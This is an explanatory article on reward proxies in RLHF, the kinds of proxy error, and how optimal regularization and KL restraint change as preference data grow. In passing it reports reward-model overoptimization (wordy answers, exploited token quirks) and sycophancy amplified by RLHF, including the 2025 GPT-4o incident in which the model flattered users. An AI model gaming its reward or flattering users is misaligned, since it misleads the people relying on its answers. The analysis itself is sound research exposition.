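# How More Proxy Data Changes the Optimal Amount of Restraint

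## What are a proxy, its errors and restraint?

In machine learning, a proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of the true reward, which is what people want from the system but usually can't measure directly. Restraint is anything that stops the fitting of a proxy, or the optimization against it, before it reaches its limit, such as a penalty, an early stop, or a cap on how far the system may move. Developers use restraint because every proxy is wrong somewhere, and a strong optimizer tends to end up where the proxy is wrong.

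The standard case is a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides the method into three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good answers that people have written. The result is the reference policy. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Next, people choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices. Finally, developers adjust the policy so that its responses score higher on the reward model.

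A label in the middle stage is a preference comparison. For example, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The user prefers the second answer. The label records only which answer the user preferred, not why. The user may have known the right name, or the longer answer may just have sounded more careful.

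To turn many such labels into a score, developers usually take a pretrained language model, swap its output layer for one that produces a single number, and fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the two responses, $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-z})$:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points means 95%. These chances depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change them.

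The proxy is the fitted score, written $\hat r$ below. To study how it differs from the true reward, researchers need a true reward they can compute. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels the comparisons, a smaller reward model is trained on those labels, and the gold model then grades the optimized policy. Early in optimization both scores rise. Later the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, which is called overoptimization. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, gives examples from chatbots, such as wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and rare tokens repeated because of some quirk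 in the reward model.

Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. A model that overfits does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy does get better at the proxy, but the proxy is the wrong task. The two overlap, however. Gao and colleagues point out that overfitting can be seen as a case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. A reward model trained on too few labels is wrong because it overfits them, so part of what looks like a bad metric is ordinary overfitting from the reward model's training. How large a part depends on where the proxy's error comes from.

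### Three kinds of error

Let $r$ be the true reward and $\hat r_M$ the proxy after fitting to $M$ comparisons. Two imaginary scores help to split the gap between them. One is $r_{\text{lab}}$, the score that an unlimited reward model would learn from infinitely many labels of the same kind. The other is $r_{\text{cap}}$, the best that the actual reward model, with its actual size and design, could do with those infinitely many labels. Then, up to a constant for each prompt,

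$$\hat r_M - r \;=\; \underbrace{(\hat r_M - r_{\text{cap}})}_{\text{sampling error}} \;+\; \underbrace{(r_{\text{cap}} - r_{\text{lab}})}_{\text{capacity error}} \;+\; \underbrace{(r_{\text{lab}} - r)}_{\text{label error}}$$

Sampling error comes from having finitely many labels, and more labels shrink it. Suppose that in the first few hundred comparisons the winning answers happen to contain more semicolons. The reward model may then learn to score semicolons highly, which later comparisons will correct. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models of Gao and colleagues barely beat chance. Random mistakes by labelers are also sampling error. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of their 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. This noise averages out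 because it follows the same formula that the reward model is built on.

Capacity error arises when the reward model cannot represent the pattern in the labels. The simplest reward model that Liu and colleagues describe is a weighted sum of features of the response. If the features record length, tone and formatting, but not who holds office in South Africa, no choice of weights will favor Ramaphosa over Zuma for the right reason. A million more labels would only make the estimates of the weights more precise. A larger model with richer features can reduce the error. Gao and colleagues dropped two reward models with under 3 million parameters because their accuracy was close to chance.

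Label error remains when both of these are gone, because the labels favor something other than what is wanted. The best-known example is sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of endorsing what the user already believes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains that if labelers lean toward answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to reward agreement, and optimizing a policy against it can amplify the bias. More labels from the same people give a more precise estimate of that biased preference, and a larger reward model learns it at least as well. Fixing the error requires a different kind of label or a deliberate correction to the reward.

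Something similar happened in a public product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have combined to cause this behavior, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favor agreeable answers. Because several changes may have contributed, the case doesn't isolate the effect of label error. It still illustrates how such an error can get past testing, since the small group of users in the company's trial also liked the model.

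Using a machine as the labeler does not remove the problem. In *From Constitutions to Control*, a 2026 paper on interpretable rewards, the language model Gemma labeled comparisons using a written constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model fitted to those labels still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The paper also describes a case in which low capacity protects against bias, because a reward model that scores responses only on a fixed rubric has trouble learning any bias that the rubric cannot express. The terms in the equation above can therefore partly cancel. Enlarging the reward model brings the proxy closer to the labels, which improves the proxy only to the extent that the labels are accurate.

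Other sources divide the errors slightly differently. Lambert's *Lecture 9* gives a list from John Schulman, one of the developers of RLHF: approximation error, when the reward model cannot fit the preferences; estimation error, when it overfits its training set; and optimization error, when the policy trains too hard against it. Approximation error is capacity error, and estimation error is sampling error. Optimization error comes from too little restraint, not from a fault in the proxy. Gao and colleagues treat the mismatch between labels and human intent as a further source of overoptimization, but their experiments exclude it by design because they use the labeler's score as the true reward.

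Capacity error and label error together make up the proxy's systematic error, the part that stays however many labels of the same kind arrive.

### Two places to hold back

Restraint can act on the fitting of the proxy. A ridge penalty adds the squared size of the reward model's weights $\eta$ to the quantity that training minimizes:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \text{loss}_i(\eta) \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert \eta\rVert^2$$

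Weight decay has nearly the same effect by shrinking the weights a little at every training step, and early stopping ends training before the fit is complete. All of these keep the reward model from fitting chance patterns in its sample. Because the loss above is an average, $\lambda$ is the penalty strength per sample. Multiplying the whole expression by $M$ gives the total strength, $M\lambda$, which is often confused with $\lambda$. A developer who goes from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 and cuts $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.001 has lowered the per-sample penalty tenfold and left the total penalty at 10.

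The developer can also apply restraint to the policy after the proxy is fixed, by limiting how far optimizing for a higher score can move the policy from the reference policy. The developer can penalize that distance, cap it, choose from only a small number of candidates, or stop reinforcement learning early.

A theorem or experiment about one of these places may not apply to the other. Restraint in fitting changes the proxy itself, and statisticians usually judge it by average error on examples like those in the training data. Restraint on the policy leaves the proxy unchanged and limits how far the policy moves toward responses that the training data may barely cover, where a few huge errors can matter more than the average. Average squared error cannot distinguish light-tailed errors, where extreme errors are very rare, from heavy-tailed ones, but *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a paper on KL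 penalties, shows that the difference matters for restraint on the policy. If the reward error is light-tailed, the best policies reach arbitrarily high true reward as the penalty loosens. If it is heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy score but are no better than the reference policy.

### Measuring the distance

The usual measure of how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

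$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the optimized policy, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under that policy than under the reference policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the reference policy gives two answers equally often and the optimized policy always gives the first, the divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.7 nats. If the optimized policy produces only responses that together have probability 1/1000 under the reference policy, and keeps their relative frequencies the same, the divergence is $\log 1000$, about 6.9 nats. Unlike an ordinary distance, the divergence can change when the two policies are swapped, and it is infinite when the optimized policy produces something that the reference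 policy never would.

The most common form of policy restraint subtracts this quantity from the score. The policy maximizes expected proxy reward minus beta times KL:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to where it started. (Liu and colleagues write $\tau$ for this weight, and Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for its inverse, so their $\beta$ rises as restraint falls.) The exact solution multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If one response scores two points above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 55 at $\beta = 0.5$.

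Aouad and colleagues replace the penalty with a KL budget, maximizing the proxy score subject to a largest allowed divergence $K$. For a fixed proxy, varying $K$ gives the same family of policies as varying $\beta$, but which $\beta$ matches a given $K$ depends on the proxy. Early RLHF work on language models avoided having to find this match by using a controller. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, the first such paper chose a target divergence and adjusted $\beta$ by at most 2% per update to stay near it. Later recipes settled on a small constant $\beta$, and some from 2026, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty toward a reference policy. Lambert links the penalty's smaller role to rewards that a program can verify, which are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. Developers' choices are weak evidence about what would be best.

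Stopping reinforcement learning early is cruder than using a penalty but may work as well. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on the divergence a run had reached, whether or not a penalty had slowed it. They warn that this result could be sensitive to training settings.

### Best-of-n

The simplest way to optimize against a proxy needs no training. Draw $n$ responses from the reference policy and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. Here restraint is a small $n$, and the divergence has a formula:

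$$\text{KL} \;=\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

A response's rank $u$ is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. The rank of a single draw from that policy is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The rank of the best of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, which is also the ratio of the new probability to the old because the uniform density is 1. Under the new density, $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/n$, so the average logarithm of the ratio is $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - (n-1)/n$.

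For $n = 16$ the formula gives 1.8 nats, for $n = 1{,}000$ it gives 5.9, and for $n = 60{,}000$ it gives 10.0. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 therefore adds only about four nats. The derivation assumes that no response is sampled twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general the formula is only an upper bound, though it is nearly exact when repeats are unlikely. If there are just two possible answers, equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds 0.7 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as $n$ increases. Long chatbot responses rarely repeat, so the formula is usually close for them.

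The formula does not include $\hat r$, because best-of-$n$ depends only on how the reward model ranks the samples. Best-of-16 therefore has a KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats, however good or bad the reward model is. For a KL-penalized policy, the size of the scores matters too, and halving every score has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. A heavier ridge penalty, insofar as it shrinks scores in proportion, therefore restrains a KL-penalized policy but does not affect best-of-$n$. Equal divergences also don't mean equal optimization across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-$n$ for a comparable effect, so a KL limit that suits one method can't be used to set the limit for the other.

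More preference comparisons reduce sampling error but not capacity error or label error. How far should the optimal amount of restraint fall as comparisons accumulate, and does the remaining systematic error set a minimum for it? Do developers relax restraint more than they should because the proxy looks better every year?

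## Why does the best penalty fall as data grows?

If a proxy has sampling error but no systematic error, restraining the fit with a penalty still helps because it keeps out some of the noise. The easiest case for working out how strong the penalty should be, and how that changes as labels accumulate, is a single unknown number.

### One unknown number

Let $\theta$ be how much better one response is than the average response. Before collecting any ratings, the developer knows only that such differences average zero and have variance $s^2$. People then give the response $n$ numerical ratings, each equal to $\theta$ plus independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The average rating $\bar x$ equals $\theta$ on average, and its noise has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The developer estimates $\theta$ as $c\,\bar x$, where $c$ lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller $c$ means more restraint.

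The error of this estimate is $-(1-c)\theta + c(\bar x-\theta)$. The two parts are independent, so the expected squared error is

$$(1-c)^2 s^2 \;+\; c^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The first term is the cost of shrinking a real difference, and the second is the noise that gets through. Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives $(1-c)s^2 = c\,\sigma^2/n$, and therefore

$$c^* = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

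A penalty produces the same shrinkage. If the developer picks the $m$ that minimizes $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-m)^2 + \lambda m^2$, the answer is $m = \bar x/(1+\lambda)$. Matching $1/(1+\lambda)$ to $c^*$ gives the best penalty:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{n s^2}\ \text{ per sample}, \qquad n\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\ \text{ in total}$$

With $s^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 25$, the numbers are as follows.

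| Ratings $n$ | Best $c$ | Per-sample penalty | Total penalty | Error with no penalty | Error with best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 1 | 25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2,500 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 25 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 |

Only the per-sample penalty falls as data grows. The total stays at 25. In this example $c^* = n/(n+25)$, which is equivalent to adding 25 imaginary ratings of zero to the real ones and taking the plain average. The imaginary ratings represent what the developer knew beforehand, which collecting more data doesn't change. As the number of real ratings grows from 25 to 2,500, the imaginary ratings' share of the average falls from a half to about 1%, and so does the share of the error that the penalty removes.

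Much the same is true of a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula. If the developer's prior is that each weight is normally distributed with mean zero and variance $s^2$, the most probable weights minimize the summed loss plus $\lVert\eta\rVert^2/(2s^2)$. The best total penalty is therefore $1/(2s^2)$, and with $M$ comparisons the best per-sample penalty is $1/(2Ms^2)$.

The constant total is a property of squared penalties. The machine-learning blog EFAVDB shows that, in the one-variable case, the best total penalty approaches a constant if the penalty is squared but decays exponentially with sample size if it is on the absolute value (L1). An L1 penalty moves every estimate toward zero by the same amount, which reduces noise only when the estimate reaches zero and stops there. If the true value isn't zero, that soon becomes extremely rare as data grows, and the penalty then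 adds bias while barely reducing noise.

### Many weights at once

A reward model has many weights to estimate. The closest problem with an exact solution is ridge regression, in which the outcome is a weighted sum of $p$ features plus noise, and the developer fits the weights to $n$ examples by least squares with a ridge penalty. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, proved that the per-sample penalty with the lowest prediction error is

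$$\lambda^* = \frac{p/n}{\text{SNR}}, \qquad \text{SNR} = \frac{\alpha^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $\alpha^2$ is the expected sum of the squared true weights and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, which the paper sets to 1. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the two.

This is the one-number formula, $\sigma^2/(ns^2)$, applied to $p$ weights. If the weights share a total variance of $\alpha^2$ equally, each has variance $s^2=\alpha^2/p$, so the best per-sample penalty is $p\sigma^2/(n\alpha^2)$. With 1,000 features and an SNR of 1, that penalty is 1 for 1,000 examples, 0.1 for 10,000 and 0.01 for 100,000, while the total penalty stays at 1,000. With the same data and SNR, doubling the number of features doubles the best penalty, because the same signal is spread over twice as many weights and each is harder to tell from noise.

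The theorem requires strong conditions. The linear model must be correct. The true weights must be random and uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance, so that no feature is more likely to matter than any other. The proof also lets $p$ and $n$ go to infinity together at a fixed ratio, with technical limits on how extreme the features can be. The features can be correlated with each other, which changes the size of the error but not which penalty is best.

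The result doesn't require the infinite limit. If the weights and the noise are both normally distributed, ridge regression with this penalty gives the posterior mean, which is the expected value of the weights given the data (Liu and Dobriban, 2019, *Ridge Regression*). *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) shows that the same penalty minimizes the error for finite $n$ and $p$, averaged over the random weights. It remains the best penalty even if the test examples have a different mix of features from the training examples, as long as the true weights are the same.

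The condition on the weights is harder to relax. In *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, Timmermans and Alvarez (2026) consider a fixed dataset with fixed true weights. The best penalty then depends on whether the weights point along directions in which the features vary a lot or a little. Their iterative procedure for computing this penalty did better than the SNR formula in simulations when noise was high or there were many features relative to examples.

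### When the best penalty is negative

The SNR formula always gives a positive penalty, but on some real datasets the best ridge penalty is negative, which means it rewards large weights. Wu and Xu (2020) show in *On the Optimal Weighted $\ell_2$ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* that this requires more parameters than examples, little noise, and a signal concentrated in the directions where the features vary most.

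When parameters outnumber examples, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and ridge regression with a vanishing penalty picks the one with the smallest weights. That choice is already a kind of restraint. Suppose that in 100 examples one feature, with variance 1, determines the outcome exactly, and there are also 10,000 irrelevant features with variance 0.01 each. The smallest-weights fit spreads part of the pattern over the irrelevant features, because many tiny weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight. This shrinks the relevant feature's weight about as much as a total ridge penalty of $10{,}000\times 0.01 = 100$ would, to about $100/(100+100)$, or half its true value. An explicit total penalty of −50 cancels half of this implicit penalty, which raises the weight to about two-thirds of its true value and reduces the squared prediction error by more than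 half.

For a related setting, *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) gives the best penalty as $p\sigma^2/\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ minus the ridge penalty already implicit in the data, where $\beta$ is the vector of true weights. The first term is the total penalty from the SNR formula. The best penalty is negative when the implicit penalty exceeds this total.

Wu and Xu proved their result for signals that line up strictly with the high-variance directions, and Patil and colleagues showed that a looser condition is enough. In one of their examples, the signal lies half along the direction of greatest variance and half along the direction of least variance, and the best penalty can still be negative when noise is low. They also proved that the best penalty is never negative when examples outnumber parameters and the test data resemble the training data. So if it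 is negative when examples are scarce, it has to rise to zero or above once they outnumber the parameters, which is an exception to the rule that the best per-sample penalty falls with more data. It rises because the hidden restraint disappears as data arrive, and the explicit penalty no longer has to offset it.

### Why the penalty needs retuning

Training code usually averages the loss over examples, so if a developer adds data without changing the settings, the total penalty grows with the dataset. In the example with ratings, suppose the developer tunes the penalty to 1 with 25 ratings and then collects 2,500 without changing it. The estimate is still half the average rating, and its expected squared error is 0.25, about 25 times the best achievable. A tuned penalty would do better with only 100 ratings, where the error is 0.20.

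Using a penalty chosen for a large dataset on a small one also increases the error. A penalty of 0.01 suits 2,500 ratings, but with 25 ratings it gives an error of 0.98, compared with 0.50 for the best penalty.

Keeping the total fixed would avoid both mistakes if the simple model were exactly right. In practice the developer doesn't know $\sigma^2/s^2$ and has to find a good penalty by trial, usually with cross-validation. Cross-validation splits the data into $K$ parts, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each part. Liu and Dobriban point out that each trial fit uses only $(K-1)/K$ of the data, so the method finds the best penalty for a smaller dataset than the final one. With five parts, the chosen per-sample penalty is 25% too high, and multiplying it by 0.8 corrects it.

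An error of that size hardly matters. On a sample of 1,000 songs, the correction lowered Liu and Dobriban's test error of about 0.85 by 0.00024. In the example with 100 ratings, a penalty 25% too high raises the error by about 1%. The error curve is flat near its minimum, so a developer can use a rough value, but not one tuned for a hundredth of the data.

### Evidence from language model pretraining

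Researchers have measured how the best penalty changes in much larger systems by varying weight decay in language model pretraining. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The researchers then measure its loss on held-out text from the same source. Training and testing use the same target, so label error doesn't affect the results.

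Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how to train models when text is scarce but computing power is not. They trained models of four sizes on repeated passes over the same 200 million tokens of web text. For each size, they tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes together, stopping when changing any one of them to a neighboring value no longer lowered the loss.

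| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of passes | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |

The usual setting is 0.1, so the best values were 8 to 32 times higher. With weight decay at 0.1, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million one, even after Kim and colleagues tuned its learning rate and number of passes. When they tuned weight decay for each size, every increase in size lowered the loss. When they tuned it only for the smallest model and reused that value, 0.8, for the others, loss no longer fell steadily with size.

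Kim and colleagues trace the habit of using a penalty of 0.1 to a 2020 recipe. In this setting, developers usually choose a penalty well below the best one because they carry over that old default. This is separate from how the best penalty changes as data grows.

Kim and colleagues repeated the search with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The best weight decay fell as tokens increased and rose as parameters increased. When both grew in proportion, it stayed near 0.8. The ridge formula gives the same pattern, since data and model size enter it only through the ratio $p/n$ if the SNR is constant. The match is loose, though. From the smallest model to the largest, the parameter count rises ninefold but the best weight decay rises only fourfold, and the search only tried values a factor of two apart.

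Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured separately what weight decay costs and what it gains. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, with up to 16 passes. They compared a weight decay of 0.1 with 1.0, later adding 0.5 and 3.0, and kept the learning rate the same throughout. To a standard formula for loss they added a term for overfitting:

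$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $U$ the number of distinct tokens, and $R$ the number of passes after the first. The coefficient $P$ measures how badly a training recipe overfits when it repeats data.

| Weight decay | Overfitting coefficient $P$ | Loss floor (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
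| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cuts the coefficient by about 70%. For a model with five parameters per distinct token that makes eight passes over its data, the overfitting term drops from 0.81 nats to 0.25. But the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, shown in the last column, goes up. When models saw each token only once, a weight decay of 1.0 gave a higher loss than 0.1 at every computing budget. As with the two terms in the one-number derivation, the stronger penalty lets less noise through but loses more of the real pattern.

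Which effect is larger depends on how much text there is. Lovelace and colleagues trained the configurations that their formula recommended for each weight decay and compared their perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. With 250 million distinct tokens and a budget of $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, strong weight decay was clearly better, at 20.3 against 23.1. With 500 million tokens and the same budget, weak weight decay was slightly better, at 18.5 against 18.8. When they tripled the budget but kept the 500 million tokens, strong weight decay was better again, at 16.6 against 18.2. Adding text therefore favored less restraint, while using more computation on the same text favored more.

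The best penalty therefore falls as data grows but rises as models get larger. In the ridge formula, doubling the data halves the best per-sample penalty, but if the number of parameters also quadruples and the SNR stays the same, the best penalty doubles. According to figures that Kim and colleagues cite, the supply of web text grows by about 3% each year, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold. If developers use much of that power to train larger models on roughly the same text, the best weight decay will go up.

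Other pretraining experiments also found that the best weight decay falls as data grows. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) fitted a formula that predicts the best weight decay from the number of tokens per parameter, and the predicted value falls as that number rises. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that a weight decay of 0.5 helped in short runs on few tokens but did worse than 0.1 elsewhere.

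The exact values don't transfer well between experiments. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that at 20 tokens per parameter, the best weight decay was 0.5 for Llama-2 models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, and 1.0 for one with 4 billion. Both values did worse than 0.1 on unrepeated text in the experiments by Lovelace and colleagues. The best value was also twice as high for the largest model even though the ratio of data to parameters was the same, which the ridge formula doesn't predict.

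Part of the effect of model size may be unrelated to overfitting. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) argues that weight decay should grow with the square root of a network's width to keep its layers' behavior stable during training, and finds the same rule with purely random data. The largest network that Kim and colleagues trained is four times as wide as the smallest, so this rule would double the best weight decay, but they found that it quadrupled. Overfitting still seems to be part of the explanation, because with weight decay fixed at 0.1, their largest model did worse on held-out text than a smaller one trained on the same data.

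These values may not suit reward models. When Kim and colleagues continued training Llama 3.2 3B, an already pretrained model, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, weight decay didn't help, even though the ratio of parameters to tokens was about the same as in the runs from scratch where 0.8 was best. This is probably because weight decay pulls weights toward zero, which is a reasonable first guess for an untrained network but a poor one for a network that already predicts text well. Reward models usually start from pretrained language models too, so the natural first guess for them is the pretrained weights. Penalizing the distance from those weights, or stopping training early, shrinks the fit toward that better guess instead of toward zero.

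## What if the proxy is systematically wrong?

When ratings have no systematic error, the best per-sample penalty shrinks toward zero as the number of ratings grows. This no longer holds if all the raters share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, which makes every rating of a long response too high and every rating of a short one too low.

### A floor under the penalty

Let $b$ be the error that all ratings of a response share. Across responses it has mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and it is unrelated to $\theta$. For any given response, the developer can't tell whether $b$ is positive or negative. The average rating $\bar x$ is now $\theta + b$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2/n$. If the developer again estimates $\theta$ as $c\,\bar x$, the expected squared error is

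$$(1-c)^2 s^2 \;+\; c^2\left(\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)$$

The only change is that $\tau^2$ joins the noise. Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives

$$c^* = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

As $n$ grows, $\sigma^2/n$ vanishes but $\tau^2$ doesn't, so $c^*$ approaches $s^2/(s^2+\tau^2)$ instead of 1. A per-sample penalty of $\lambda$ shrinks the average by $1/(1+\lambda)$, so the best penalty is

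$$\lambda^* = \frac{\tau^2}{s^2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n s^2}\ \text{ per sample}, \qquad n\lambda^* = \frac{n\tau^2}{s^2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\ \text{ in total}$$

The per-sample penalty still falls with more data, but never below $\tau^2/s^2$. So the total penalty, which was constant without systematic error, must now grow with the dataset.

Take $s^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=25$ as before, and let $\tau^2=0.25$, so that a typical shared error is half the size of a typical true difference.

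| Ratings $n$ | Best $c$ | Per-sample penalty | Total penalty | Error at best $c$ | Error if the developer ignores $\tau^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.44 | 1.25 | 31.25 | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.333 | 0.360 |
| 2,500 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 650 | 0.206 | 0.255 |

A developer who ignores $\tau^2$ uses the old formula, which sets $c$ to 0.50, 0.80 and 0.99 for 25, 100 and 2,500 ratings. More ratings do lower the optimal restraint, but this developer lowers it much further. With 25 ratings, ignoring $\tau^2$ barely raises the error, because the random noise is much larger than the shared error. With 100 ratings, the noise and the shared error have equal variance, and ignoring $\tau^2$ raises the error by 8%. With 2,500 ratings, it raises the error by 24%, and the developer's per-sample penalty of 0.01 is 26 times too low.

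More data lowers the error under both rules here only because $\tau^2$ is fairly small. If $\tau^2$ is more than half of $s^2$, the error of the rule that ignores it eventually rises as ratings accumulate. With $\tau^2=1$, that rule's error rises from 0.75 at 25 ratings to 0.84 at 100 and 0.99 at 2,500, which is about what the developer would get by ignoring the ratings and guessing zero for every response. The best rule's error falls from 0.67 to 0.56 to 0.50. Patil and colleagues prove a similar result for ridge regression with many features. If the penalty minimizes error on the test data, and is allowed to be negative, more training data never raises that error, even when the test data have different inputs and different true weights. This is not guaranteed for a fixed penalty.

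Adding labels from people with different biases does lower the floor. If four groups with independent biases each provide the same number of ratings, the variance of the shared error drops from 0.25 to 0.0625, and so does the floor.

### Counting the data for less

With unlimited biased ratings, the lowest achievable error in the example is 0.20, exactly what 100 unbiased ratings would give. To see why, write the combined variance of the shared error and the noise as

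$$\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n} = \sigma^2\left(\frac1n+\frac1\alpha\right), \qquad \alpha=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}=100$$

So $n$ biased ratings are worth $1/(1/n+1/\alpha)$ unbiased ones. That makes 25 ratings worth 20, 100 worth 50, and 2,500 worth 96.

The same formula appears in a general method from Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before the data come in. It multiplies this by the likelihood, the probability of the data under that hypothesis, and rescales to get the posterior. The calculation assumes that the data came from the model exactly as recorded. Miller and Dunson assume only that the recorded data are close to some unseen data that did come from the model. They measure closeness by KL divergence, and because nobody knows how large the gap is, they give it an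 exponential distribution with mean $1/\alpha$. They call the result a coarsened posterior. To a good approximation, it comes from raising the likelihood to the power

$$\zeta_n = \frac{1}{1+n/\alpha}$$

before combining it with the prior. Raising a likelihood to a power has the same effect as multiplying the number of observations by that power, so $n$ observations count as $n\zeta_n = 1/(1/n+1/\alpha)$. However large the dataset, it never counts for more than $\alpha$ observations. If $\theta$ and the noise are normally distributed, the coarsened posterior's estimate of $\theta$ is $c^*\bar x$, with the $c^*$ derived above.

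Miller and Dunson illustrate the method with a coin. The prior gives a probability of one half to the coin being fair and spreads the other half evenly over all possible chances of heads. Recording mistakes might shift the frequency of heads by about 0.02. Near one half, a shift of $\varepsilon$ corresponds to a KL divergence of about $2\varepsilon^2$, so they set $\alpha = 1/(2\times 0.02^2) = 1{,}250$. The coin is fair, but recording mistakes make it look like one that lands heads 51% of the time. If exactly 51% of the recorded tosses are heads, their formulas give the following probabilities that the coin is fair.

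| Tosses | Standard posterior | Coarsened posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 100,000 | less than 0.000001 | 0.96 |

A thousand tosses are too few to tell 51% heads from 50%, so both methods favor a fair coin. With 100,000 tosses, the standard method's probability that the coin is fair is close to zero, because the method doesn't allow for bad records as an explanation for the extra heads. The coarsened method's probability stays at 0.96. The coarsened method can still reject a fair coin when the discrepancy is well beyond the tolerance. With 56% heads, its probability that the coin is fair falls to about 0.003 as tosses accumulate.

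The same thing happens when a model estimates how many groups a dataset contains. Miller and Dunson generated data from two groups with slightly lopsided distributions and fitted a model that assumes symmetric, bell-shaped groups. As the sample grew, the coarsened posterior settled on two groups, but the standard posterior kept adding more, because several small symmetric groups can imitate a lopsided one.

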